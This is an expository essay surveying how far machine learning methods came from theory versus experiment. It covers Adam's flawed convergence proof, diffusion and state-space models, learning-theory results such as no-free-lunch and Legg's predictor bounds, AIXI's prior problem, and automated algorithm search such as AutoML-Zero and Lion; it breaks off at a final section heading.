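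### Adam and its faulty proof

Adam's history has less theory behind it. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, wanted an optimiser that needed little tuning and could handle noisy or sparse gradients. *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) describes the result as roughly a combination of momentum and RMSprop. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

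m(new) = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v(new) = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The weight then moves by −αm/√v, where α is the learning rate. Kingma and Ba also corrected both averages for starting at zero.

They also claimed to have proved a theorem about the optimiser's regret, which is its total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The theorem implied that average regret would shrink to zero on simple bowl-shaped or straight-line losses, but Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found in 2018 that it was false. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) traces the main error to what amounts to an assumption that Adam's effective step size never grows. It can grow, because v falls when recent gradients are small.

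*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) gives a short counterexample to Adam's convergence that works for every fixed choice of β₁ and β₂. A single weight x must stay between −1 and 1, and the slope of the loss repeats the pattern 2 + δ, −1, −1, where δ is small and positive. Each cycle adds δx to the total loss, so the best choice is x = −1. If β₁ and β₂ are both zero, every step has the same length however steep the slope. Adam therefore takes one step left and two steps right in each cycle, and ends up at the worst choice, x = 1.

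GPT-3's developers used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. With these settings, the formulas in the proof give a drift to the right only if δ is below about 0.0027, and the drift is then only about 0.0019 times the learning rate per cycle. The resulting average regret is less than 0.002, so the example refutes the theorem but gives little reason to worry in practice. Reddi and colleagues had a more severe example, in which a slope of 1,010 follows every hundred slopes of −10 and Adam again goes to the wrong end. It shows how dividing by recent gradients can make Adam give too little weight to a rare but important signal.

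Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found a mistake in AMSGrad's proof too and repaired it. AMSGrad has better guarantees than Adam but never seems to have become as popular. Heilman and Mohanty note that the developers of BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used Adam or AdamW with settings covered by the 2018 counterexample.

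Researchers still disagree about why Adam does better than plain gradient descent on transformers. Yushun Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that different parts of a transformer have very different curvatures, so they need different step sizes. In 2025, Teodora Srećković and colleagues found that well-tuned gradient descent came close to Adam when the batches were small. Neither result depends on the original theorem.

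### Diffusion models and the altered loss

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, owe much more to theory. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took the idea from thermodynamics in 2015. They gradually added noise to images until no structure remained, then trained a network to reverse the process. If each step adds little enough noise, each reverse step approximately follows a bell curve, so the network only has to learn its mean and variance. Their training loss was a bound on the probability the model assigns to the data.

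Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a similar method in 2019 from score matching, which estimates the slope of the data's log density. Suppose every data point is −1 or 1, equally often, and someone adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A noisy value of 0.5 then has a 98% chance of having come from 1. The average original value for that noisy value is 0.964, so the expected noise is −0.464. Dividing by the noise variance of 0.25 and reversing the sign gives 1.86, which is the slope of the noisy data's log density at 0.5. A network trained to predict noise therefore also learns which way to move to reach more likely data.

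Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel combined the two approaches in 2020. In the loss they derived from theory, with one of their two settings for the variance, an error in predicting the noise counts about 27 times as much at step 2 as at step 100. They tried counting every step equally instead. On small photographs, this improved the Fréchet distance, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 13.5 to 3.2. It slightly worsened the quantity that the derived loss optimises, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per colour value.

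The theory thus supplied the structure of the method, but an experiment showed that a different objective made better pictures. In 2023, Diederik Kingma and Ruiqi Gao partly explained this change by showing that some reweighted losses are equivalent to the original bound on data with extra noise added, if the weights change only in one direction as the noise increases.

### State-space models and the missing 1/t

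In a state-space model, a network reads a sequence while updating a fixed-size memory. Albert Gu, Tri Dao and colleagues derived the update in 2020 by asking how a memory with only a few numbers could best summarise everything seen so far. Their method, HiPPO, stores the coefficients of the polynomial that fits the whole history most closely. With a single coefficient c, the best fit to an input u is its average, which changes over time t as

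dc/dt = (u − c)/t

With more coefficients, the same argument gives a particular matrix A that specifies how they affect one another. In an early version of the model, replacing a random matrix with this one raised accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits, read one pixel at a time, from 60% to 98%, which is unusually direct evidence that the theory helped.

The first widely used model, S4 (2021), kept the matrix but left out the division by t, which changes what the memory stores. If the input is 1 for ten seconds and 0 for the next ten, the derived rule ends with c = 0.5, the true average. Without the 1/t, and with no other change of timescale, c falls to about 0.00005 because old inputs fade. S4 was nevertheless the first model to do better than chance on a test with sequences of 16,384 pixels. In 2022, Gu and other colleagues acknowledged that nobody had known what the matrix meant without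 the division, and they worked out a new interpretation in which the memory fits the input history, giving exponentially less weight to older inputs.

Later versions dropped more of the theory. Ankit Gupta and colleagues found in 2022 that a diagonal matrix, in which the memory's numbers no longer affect one another, worked about as well. Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, stores or ignores information depending on the current input, so the fixed equation behind HiPPO no longer applies. In one of their comparisons, a random starting matrix did as well as one based on HiPPO. Mamba-2 reduced the matrix to a single number for each group of units. The fast, simple way to update a memory remained, but the polynomials that had led Gu and his colleagues to it had become largely unnecessary.

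### Algorithms that did come from learning theory

Support vector machines are a clearer success for derivation. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had studied when a classifier that fits its training data will also work on new data. One relevant quantity is the margin γ, the distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. If all the data lie within a distance R of the origin, the effective complexity of classifiers with this margin is at most about R²/γ², however many features each example has. With R = 10 and γ = 1, the limit is about 100 even for a million features.

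In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik turned this into an algorithm that finds the widest margin. For examples x_i with labels y_i of 1 or −1, it solves

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1

The solution depends only on dot products between examples. Replacing these with another measure of similarity, called a kernel, lets the same algorithm draw curved boundaries.

Boosting came from a question in learning theory. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a method that does only slightly better than guessing can always be turned into an accurate one. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can, and he and Yoav Freund later developed AdaBoost, which trains a series of weak classifiers and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. If each classifier is right on 60% of the examples by weight, the combined classifier's error on the training data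 after T rounds is at most e^(−0.02T). With 1,000 training examples, 346 rounds are enough to guarantee that it classifies all of them correctly.

Neural networks displaced both methods on images, speech and language mainly because they learn their own features. A support vector machine uses a kernel chosen before training, and a kernel that compares pixels treats two photographs of the same cat as very different if the cat has moved. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a convolutional network had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival, which relied on hand-designed features.

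Computation was also a factor. A full table of similarities between ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would have 1.4 trillion entries. But Rahimi, in *Random Kitchen Sinks*, described randomised versions of AdaBoost and support vector machines that could fit millions of examples within minutes, so the computation the original algorithms needed can't be the whole reason they lost.

Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found in 2022 that methods based on decision trees, including boosted ones, still did better than neural networks on typical medium-sized tables. In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a neural network, beat the tree-based methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN learns from synthetic tables to approximate Bayesian prediction, so it is a practical example of amortised inference.

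### The alchemy exchange

Ali Rahimi, then at Google, and Ben Recht had helped to develop those randomised methods, and one of their papers won an award at the NIPS machine learning conference in December 2017. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that alchemists also made useful discoveries, and that machine learning was collecting tricks that worked but that few people understood.

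In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's criticism insulting and wrong. He wrote that telescopes came before the theory of optics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics, because theorists study complicated things only once they have become important. He also thought the demand for theory was dangerous. In his view, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because the networks were not guaranteed to converge, and had turned to methods they could prove theorems about.

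This can't fully explain the popularity of support vector machines, because they also performed well. In 2002 Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf used one to reach an error rate of 0.56% on handwritten digits, compared with 0.7% for the best network that LeCun and his colleagues had reported in 1998. But LeCun's warning fits the later history of perception, where the methods with the best guarantees did not scale best.

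The two sides were closer than the insult suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi denied that the main problem was a lack of theory and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could understand. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht wrote that the most important part of rigour is "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted controlled experiments that explain a result rather than changes that only raise a benchmark score. Santurkar's noise test, published the following year, is a good example of such an experiment. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* describes later proposals from Rahimi and several colleagues, including ablations and basic sanity tests.

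The addendum also points out that engineers adjust network designs until gradient descent or Adam can train them. A different optimiser may then do worse because engineers chose the designs to suit the old one. A method's popularity today is therefore weak evidence that it would have won if researchers had spent as long developing its rivals.

### Which innovations made training more efficient?

Counting components gives small and large improvements equal weight. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure each innovation's contribution by how many times more computation an old method needs to match the loss of a new one. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier used statistical methods to estimate a total gain of 22,000 times in language models between 2012 and 2023.

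Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, and measured the computation needed to reach a fixed loss:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position markers | 1.44× |
| Gated activation (SwiGLU) instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
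| Different learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05× |

These gains don't simply multiply. If they did, replacing four newer components with older ones would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it fell by a factor of 1.33. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this scale, far short of 22,000 times.

The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with computation, from 7.9 times at one loss level to 29 times at a lower one. Switching back to the older transformer parts hardly changed the slope. Extending the curves to 2023 computing budgets gave a total gain of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and the change from OpenAI's early scaling recipe to DeepMind's Chinchilla recipe for another factor of 3.7. Together they make up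 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for gains that multiply.

Vaswani and colleagues chose the transformer's details largely through translation experiments, and DeepMind replaced one fitted curve with a better one. Neither change was derived from a theory of learning. If the estimate is right, most of the measured gain in this period came from empirical work, although theory suggested some details.

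The extrapolation is a weak point. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* points out that it reaches about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. In Gundlach and colleagues' own checks, changing the gap between the two slopes by 25%, while holding the loss fixed at a budget inside the tested range, gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times. LSTMs might also have scaled better if anyone had tuned them as thoroughly as transformers.

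The study did not test training data experimentally, and data may account for more of the progress than any algorithm. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained models using different combinations of recipes and public text collections from between 2019 and 2025. At their largest compute budget, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The models were small and were tested on fairly easy questions, and larger models may depend less on careful filtering. Data curation is also mostly empirical. Some teams train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model, then train a model on those pages to check.

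Both studies measure how much computation a change saves, which undervalues changes that make large training runs possible. Normalisation and carefully chosen starting weights, for instance, can keep a long run from failing even when they save little computation in a short one. The studies also don't measure the value of methods that old and new systems share. Comparing a transformer with an LSTM can't show how much backpropagation contributed, because engineers train both with it.

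## Whether a compact theory of intelligence can exist and be used

Researchers may have relied on experiment so often because nobody had found the right theory yet, or because no such theory exists. Several theorems seem to support the second explanation, but they rule out less than people often suppose, because most of them concern learners that must cope with every possible problem, or with every problem that some program could generate.

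### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms are equally good on average if every possible problem counts equally. For yes-or-no questions, each algorithm's average accuracy on examples it hasn't seen is exactly 50%.

Suppose there are three mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous. A learner sees the labels of the first two and guesses the third. One learner guesses that the third is like the first, and another guesses the opposite. There are eight possible labelings. Whatever the first two labels are, the third mushroom is edible in one of the two remaining labelings and poisonous in the other. Any guess is right in one of the two, so each learner is right in four of the eight cases, and no other rule can do better.

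Now suppose that mushrooms growing together tend to be alike, and that the two labelings in which all three match each have a probability of 1/4, while the other six each have a probability of 1/12. The first learner is then right two-thirds of the time and the second one-third.

The theorem therefore rules out a learner that beats the others without any assumptions about its problems. Researchers can still derive a learner from a theory with explicit assumptions. *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that Solomonoff induction and AIXI avoid the theorem this way, by giving more weight to structured problems.

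Many people have also concluded from the theorem that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems look nothing like a uniform sample. If someone labels examples by tossing a fair coin, the chance that any program can shorten the list of labels by 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million. Real labels compress far more than that. Suppose a network gives the correct label of each of 50,000 yes-or-no examples a probability of 0.9. Encoding the labels then takes about 7,600 bits instead of 50,000, so there is still a saving if describing the network takes fewer than 42,400 bits. Goldblum and colleagues did this calculation for real tables and photographs, counting the bits for the network and the decoding program. In most cases the total was well below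 the size of the raw labels.

They also argue that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns, even on kinds of data they weren't designed for. They arranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks as images and trained convolutional networks on them. The tables had no spatial structure, yet they could prove that the networks would predict new rows better than chance. GPT-3 also gave much higher probabilities to number sequences generated by short formulas, and untrained language models with random weights had a similar bias.

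A single procedure can also contain many specialised learners and pick one by testing them on held-out data. If it picks the best of 1,000 learners using 10,000 held-out examples, a standard bound gives 95% confidence that the chosen learner's true error is at most 2.2 percentage points above its measured error. With a million learners, this limit rises only to 2.9 points.

This is a good answer to the claim that general learners are impossible, but it gives little guidance on how to design one. The advice to prefer simple patterns fits convolutional networks, transformers and many methods that work worse than either. Some researchers also doubt that simplicity belongs in the theory. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that Solomonoff's predictor is reliable because it gives some weight to every computable source, and that one can define the same predictors without favouring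 short programs. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging an agent across many environments, as Legg and Hutter propose, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Goldblum and colleagues have the stronger case for simplicity because they treat it as a measurable fact about data instead of a rule of reasoning.

### Powerful predictors must be complex

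The contrary program described earlier shows that no computer can learn every pattern that a program could generate. Hilary Putnam used this argument in 1963 to criticise Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) added a measure of how complex a predictor has to be.

Legg's predictor reads a sequence of bits and predicts the next one. It has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. Legg assumes unlimited memory and computing time, and uses "complexity" to mean Kolmogorov complexity.

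The proof starts with any predictor p. The contrary program, which reverses each of p's guesses, needs only p's own code and a few extra instructions, so the sequence it produces is at most slightly more complex than p. This means that every predictor fails completely on some sequence about as simple as itself. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence with a complexity of n bits or less. The contrary sequence must then have a complexity of more than n, and therefore

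K(p) > n − c

where K(p) is the predictor's complexity and c is a constant. A predictor that can learn everything up to a complexity of a million bits must itself contain about a million bits.

Such predictors exist. Legg's version stores how many programs of at most n bits produce output forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have produced enough symbols, then predicts using one whose output matches the data. No general method can compute the stored number, and the predictor can't infer it from the sequence, so someone would have to supply it.

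Legg also proved that mathematicians can't identify the most powerful predictors. Suppose there were a proof that some particular predictor could learn every sequence of complexity n, where n is a million. A short program could check all possible proofs in order until it found one like this, then print the predictor. The program would need only a fixed set of instructions and a few dozen bits to specify n. But the predictor would have to contain about a million bits, and a short program can't print something so complex, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that such proofs stop being possible when n is around 1,000 bits, the length of a sentence or two of text.

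He concluded that the development of very general predictors "must become mainly an experimental endeavour". This makes his theorem the most direct formal argument for finding learning algorithms by experiment rather than deriving them from theory.

### Does a short learning rule escape?

A modern learning rule is short compared with the network it produces. The code that trains a language model might fit in a few million bits, while the finished weights take up trillions. This difference might suggest that the rule can stay simple because the complexity comes from the data.

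Legg's theorem still applies to the rule. His predictor is the whole program that turns past symbols into a guess. If a network learns only from the sequence it is predicting, the program computes the weights from that sequence, so they don't count towards K(p). A training program of a few million bits must therefore fail on some sequence of about the same complexity, however many weights it adjusts. If engineers first train the network on a trillion bits of other text, the weights do count, and the theorem no longer guarantees a failure at such low complexity. But ordinary text is unlikely to contain the information that Legg's most powerful predictors need, such as how many programs run for ever.

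The better reply is that the sequences in the proof are extremely unusual. A simple predictor can learn a great deal of complex information if the information has a learnable structure. For example, a short program that looks for repetition and continues it will eventually predict a random billion-bit string that repeats forever. Legg proved a much more general result. After seeing n symbols, one fixed, short predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next symbol using the first program whose output matches the symbols so far. It eventually learns any sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, for all large n. At the 400th symbol, that limit is about 10^120 steps, roughly the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of how many operations the observable universe could have performed in its history.

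So the theorem doesn't rule out a compact predictor for everything that could happen in our universe. Legg's paper contains one, with a proof that it works, but by the 50th symbol it needs about 5 × 10^30 steps to make its next guess. Legg notes that his argument also holds for predictors with limited computing time, because reversing a guess takes hardly any extra time. Any fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is almost as fast to generate. But generating that sequence means simulating the predictor at every step, and there is no reason to expect weather, proteins or English sentences to be produced this way.

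*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) describes the result as ending hope for a practical algorithm that can learn "any computable data". This is accurate, but engineers don't need an algorithm that general. The limit on proof similarly applies only to the claim that a predictor can learn everything up to a high complexity. Context tree weighting, for instance, provably works well on a restricted class of sources. A compact theory could succeed if it identified a class small enough to learn quickly and large enough to include what people care about.

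### A bad choice of universal machine

The length of a program, and therefore its weight in Solomonoff's formula, depends on the computer that runs it. Theorists often treat this as a minor detail because one universal machine can simulate another with a program of fixed length, so changing machines changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. Sterkenburg replies that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that two choices of machine can give very different probabilities to the same data.

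A predictor gradually corrects a bad starting point because data keep arriving, but an agent's actions determine which data it sees, so it may never correct one. Leike and Hutter (2015) demonstrate this with a "dogmatic prior" in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

Suppose somebody wants AIXI always to pull the left of two levers. They define an environment called hell, which behaves exactly like the usual mixture of environments, ξ, as long as the agent pulls the left lever. If the agent ever pulls the right one, it gets no reward from then on. The new mixture is

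ξ′ = ½ × hell + (ε/2) × ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate universal prior, and some universal machine corresponds to it.

Let ε be 0.1, and suppose the left lever pays 0.6 per pull and the right lever would pay 1. The odds in favour of hell start at 10 to 1 and are the same after a million pulls of the left lever, because hell and the ordinary mixture predict the same results for that lever. The agent therefore expects at most 1/11, or about 0.09, per pull if it switches and 0.6 if it doesn't, so it never tries the right lever.

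The same construction works for any computable behaviour that keeps earning more than ε. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly but does worse than tossing a coin, because it has a dogmatic belief in a rule that is right only a third of the time. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also depends on the choice of machine. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when a different machine sets the weights, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum on a suitable machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops a time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

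The obvious remedy is to require a natural machine, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another. He hoped the rankings would settle into a stable distribution, but none exists. Another proposal is to require that the chosen machine and an ordinary reference machine can imitate each other with short programs. This still leaves the choice of reference machine, and it may not exclude a simple dogma. In the lever example, the dogmatic machine needs only 4 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one needs little more than descriptions of "always pull left" and of ε, apart from fixed constants.

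Adding exploration is more promising. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Meulemans and colleagues note that this can ease the problem. The average performance of Tor Lattimore's BayesExp approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine it starts with. But BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet this guarantee after falling into an inescapable trap, by doing as well as any agent could inside it.

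Exploration is much safer when every mistake is reversible. Leike and Hutter mention a class of such environments in which an agent that plans far enough ahead eventually behaves optimally without added exploration. So whether an agent needs protection from its prior depends partly on its environment. Leike and Hutter call AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence because it specifies the best action only after someone has chosen the universal Turing machine that defines its prior. This is a serious gap in AIXI as a foundation, though it might still be filled.

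### Short descriptions that nobody can find

The next obstacle concerns computing time. A pattern may have a short description that no practical algorithm can find.

Encryption relies on data that has a short description which is infeasible to find without the key. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a secret key of, say, 256 bits into millions of bits that look random. The program and key are enough to reproduce the whole output, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Without the key, the obvious method is to try up to 2^256 keys, or about 10^77. If the generator is secure, no efficient method predicts the next bit noticeably better than chance, although Solomonoff's ideal predictor would soon learn the sequence.

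*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys what theorists know about this problem. Meta-complexity is the study of how hard it is to measure complexity, for example by deciding whether a short, fast program can produce a given string. The paper describes five "learning paradises", each of which assumes that an efficient algorithm exists for a very general learning task. The most ambitious algorithm could continue any sequence from an efficient random source, using an amount of data that grows reasonably with the length of the source's description. This would be a practical version of Solomonoff's predictor. The least ambitious would only have to predict the output of an unknown circuit slightly better than chance, and only on average over the circuits and examples that some efficient process produces.

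Even the least ambitious algorithm, which only has to predict slightly better than chance, would break modern cryptography. Suppose a sealed box contains either a cipher-like function with a secret key or a function chosen at random. Someone could train the algorithm on examples from the box and then test it on a new input. It would be right slightly more than half the time if the box contained the cipher-like function, but no more than half the time if the function were random, because a random function's earlier outputs are unrelated to the new one. Repeating the test would show which function was in the box, and a secure cipher is supposed to make this impossible.

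If secure cryptography exists, none of the five paradises does. Most computer scientists believe that secure cryptography exists, but nobody has proved it. If every problem with easily checked solutions had an efficient algorithm that worked on almost all inputs, all five paradises would be possible. Researchers also don't know whether a fast method for measuring compressibility would solve other famously hard problems.

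Goldberg and colleagues stress that the success of machine learning doesn't contradict any of this. The theorems concern arbitrary circuits, and no deployed learning algorithm is known to have such a broad guarantee or to break standard encryption. The survey is also encouraging for people who want to derive algorithms, because in many settings a learner can be constructed from a program that only distinguishes structured data from random data, without identifying the structure. These constructions are mostly too general to use directly, but the survey suggests that similar ideas may work for narrower tasks.

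The limits also apply to algorithms that engineers find by trial and error. Experimenters can't find an efficient learner that doesn't exist, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to learners however they are found. Only Legg's result about proofs gives experimenters an advantage, since they can use a powerful predictor without proving how powerful it is. But they couldn't confirm by testing that it would learn every sequence up to some complexity, either.

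### Is intelligence more like momentum or fitness?

These theorems do not rule out a compact theory of the learning problems that people and machines actually face. AI safety researchers have long argued informally about whether one exists, often when discussing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work on ideal reasoning includes logical induction.

In his 2018 essay "Realism about rationality", Richard Ngo named the argument and criticised a mindset that treats reasoning and intelligence as more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, whether an object is made of lead or rubber, and this definition works everywhere in classical mechanics. An animal's fitness depends on many details. White fur, for example, helps a hare in snow but harms it on bare ground, and no short formula gives a hare's fitness from a description of its body.

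A theorist can hope to find the laws of intelligence and build on them if intelligence resembles momentum, but if it resembles fitness, a short definition may exist and still leave nearly all the work undone. Ngo later described the main disagreement as how much the limiting case of unlimited intelligence can reveal about the systems people will actually build. The results on approximating AIXI are directly relevant because they show that an agent can come very close to the ideal on average and still behave terribly in particular environments.

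One reader replied to Ngo with a story about two groups of early astronomers. One group thinks that planets must follow a simple rule and guesses that they move in circles. The other thinks that nature is too complicated for any rule. The first group is wrong about the circles but right to look for a simple rule. The story is a fair warning against giving up after early theories fail. But we remember planetary motion because the search succeeded, and one success is weak evidence of how often such searches succeed.

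Biologists can't calculate fitness from scratch, but they can predict the effects of selective breeding with a simple equation. It multiplies the difference between the selected parents and their generation's average by the trait's heritability. If the parents are 4 centimetres taller than average and the heritability of height is 0.5, their offspring should be 2 centimetres taller than average. A breeder has to measure the heritability, much as an engineer who uses μP has to measure a base learning rate. A theory of intelligence could also make useful predictions from measured quantities, even if it didn't resemble mechanics.

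Other replies questioned whether Ngo had found the real disagreement. One defender of the institute's research thought the meaning of "realism" was unclear and suspected that rejecting it would hardly change the case for the research. *Something like realism about rationality*, a summary of the debate, adds "something like" to the name because the participants can't agree on what the main dispute is.

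Ngo has since come to accept something very close to the view he criticised. He agrees with a commenter that there was already a rich field of work on thinking, including Alan Turing on computation, Kurt Gödel on logic and Noam Chomsky on syntax, and he would add game theory. Turing's work is probably the best precedent for a compact theory. His definition of a universal machine takes a few pages and covers every digital computer, and he used it to show that some problems have no algorithm. Programmers still had to invent fast ways to sort a list or search a database. A theory of intelligence might likewise define the problem and its limits but leave researchers to find good algorithms.

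### Does the missing theory concern the data?

The no-free-lunch theorem and the hardness results both show that a learner's success depends on what it has to learn. This has led some critics of learning mechanics to argue that theorists should study data instead of training. They point out that theories of training have become very sophisticated but still contribute little to the leading language models, and they conclude that the important complexity must be in the data. Simon and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that data distributions "have defied simple characterization" even though researchers can inspect every training example.

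An experiment from 2016 supports the critics. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on photographs with randomly chosen labels. The networks fitted the training labels almost perfectly, but the labels contained no pattern that would apply to new photographs. Similar networks trained in the same way on the true labels generalised well. A theory that considers only the architecture and the update rule cannot explain this difference.

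A theory of data would also have to explain when training on one task helps with another. People can see that a model trained to write Python should learn Ruby more easily than jet engine design, but nobody can yet calculate this from the loss functions of the three tasks. Poggio and Gabrieli's proposal that useful functions are built from simple parts is a start, but it doesn't yet provide a way to measure how similar two tasks are.

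But data alone can't explain generalisation either. A program that stores its training examples in a table and guesses at random on everything else learns nothing general from any dataset. In the mushroom example, the first learner was right two-thirds of the time because its rule matched the tendency of neighbouring mushrooms to be alike. Reversing the rule or removing the tendency would have eliminated its advantage. Today's theories of training are of limited use, but this is only weak evidence that a theory of data would be more useful, because both might turn out to be too difficult.

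Some existing mathematics already treats the learner and the data together. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, show that Solomonoff's sum over programs contains a close approximation to Bayesian learning with any statistical model that a computer can handle, under some technical conditions. It follows that the number of bits Solomonoff's predictor needs to encode n examples is at most about

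n × (loss of the best weights) + λ log₂ n

plus smaller terms and a constant that covers the description of the model. The number λ, called the learning coefficient, measures how much the model's flexibility costs. In traditional statistical models it is half the number of weights. In neural networks it can be much smaller, because many different settings of the weights may do the same thing.

A tiny network with two weights, a and b, predicts a·tanh(bx). If the true relationship is an S-shaped curve of this form, only one pair of values fits, apart from reversing both signs, and λ is 1. If the true relationship is flat at zero, the network fits it whenever either weight is zero, and λ is ½. With a million examples, the complexity term is about 20 bits for the curve and 10 bits for the flat line. The network is the same in both cases, so its complexity also depends on the relationship it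 is learning. To calculate λ in advance for a language model, theorists would need a mathematical description of the structure in its training text, which nobody has.

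## Whether automated research favours search or theory

A computer can search for learning algorithms without any mathematical description of the training data. It generates candidates, trains a model with each one, scores the results and makes new candidates from the best. If machines become good enough at this, researchers may have little use for a theory of learning, though the same machines might also get better at theory.

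### Evolving a program from nothing

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to build in as little as possible. Each candidate is a short program with three parts. One sets up a small memory, one makes a prediction, and one changes the memory after seeing the right answer. The programs use 65 basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying a vector by a number, and none that come from machine learning. A program's score is its typical accuracy, after training, on new examples from several tasks.

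The search starts with a pool of empty programs. In each cycle, the computer deletes the oldest program, picks about ten others at random, and copies the best of them with a random change, such as an extra instruction. Guessing whole programs at random would be too slow. Good ones can be as rare as one in 10^12 even for a trivial task, so a single processor core testing 10,000 programs a second would need about three years to find one.

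Real and colleagues then generated data with small neural networks and searched for programs that could predict it. When they scored programs on a single network's data, the best program had that network's weights written into its code. When they used as many as 100 networks, no fixed set of weights could fit them all, and the search produced a program that learned its weights by backpropagation. The rediscovery is striking, although for this experiment the researchers had allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs.

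With the wider set of operations, the best program classified pairs of image categories with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. It added noise to its inputs, rescaled its gradients and accumulated its weights over time, all similar to techniques already in use. In searches on tasks with ten categories, 24 of 30 runs produced programs that set the learning rate from the average of the weights, compared with none of the 30 control runs. Real and colleagues say they don't know why.

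### Lion and the trouble with small tests

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for an optimiser that people would use in practice. They started from AdamW instead of an empty program, because none of two million random programs had been nearly as good. Each test trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip, and the whole search took about 3,000 chip-days.

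The models they cared about could take more than 10,000 times as much computation as these tests. In many runs, scores on the small tests kept rising while performance on tasks about 500 times larger began to fall. The programs had adapted to the small tests, much as a network can memorise its training data. Chen and colleagues therefore retested promising programs on a series of larger tasks, then simplified the winner, whose steps had included an arcsine. The result was Lion:

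u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w(new) = w − η(u + λw)

m(new) = 0.99m + 0.01g

Here g is the gradient for a weight w, m is a running average of past gradients, η is the learning rate and λ sets the weight decay. Apart from the decay, every weight moves by the same amount at each step. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it keeps one running average instead of two.

Theory can explain part of this after the fact. The argument used to derive Muon's update also gives a sign update if the limit is on how far any single weight may move. The decay limits the size of each weight. If w is greater than 1/λ, then λw is greater than 1, so u + λw is positive whatever the gradient, and the weight must shrink. Lizhang Chen and colleagues showed later in 2023 that Lion in effect minimises the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. But neither argument predicts the values 0.9 and 0.99, or that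 using two different averages would help.

Lion's developers measured up to a fivefold reduction in the computation needed to pre-train one family of image models, and Google used Lion in its search advertising system. Its advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant on some large language datasets. Lion treats each weight separately, whereas the fastest optimisers in the controlled comparison described earlier all worked on whole matrices.

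### DiscoRL learns the update rule itself

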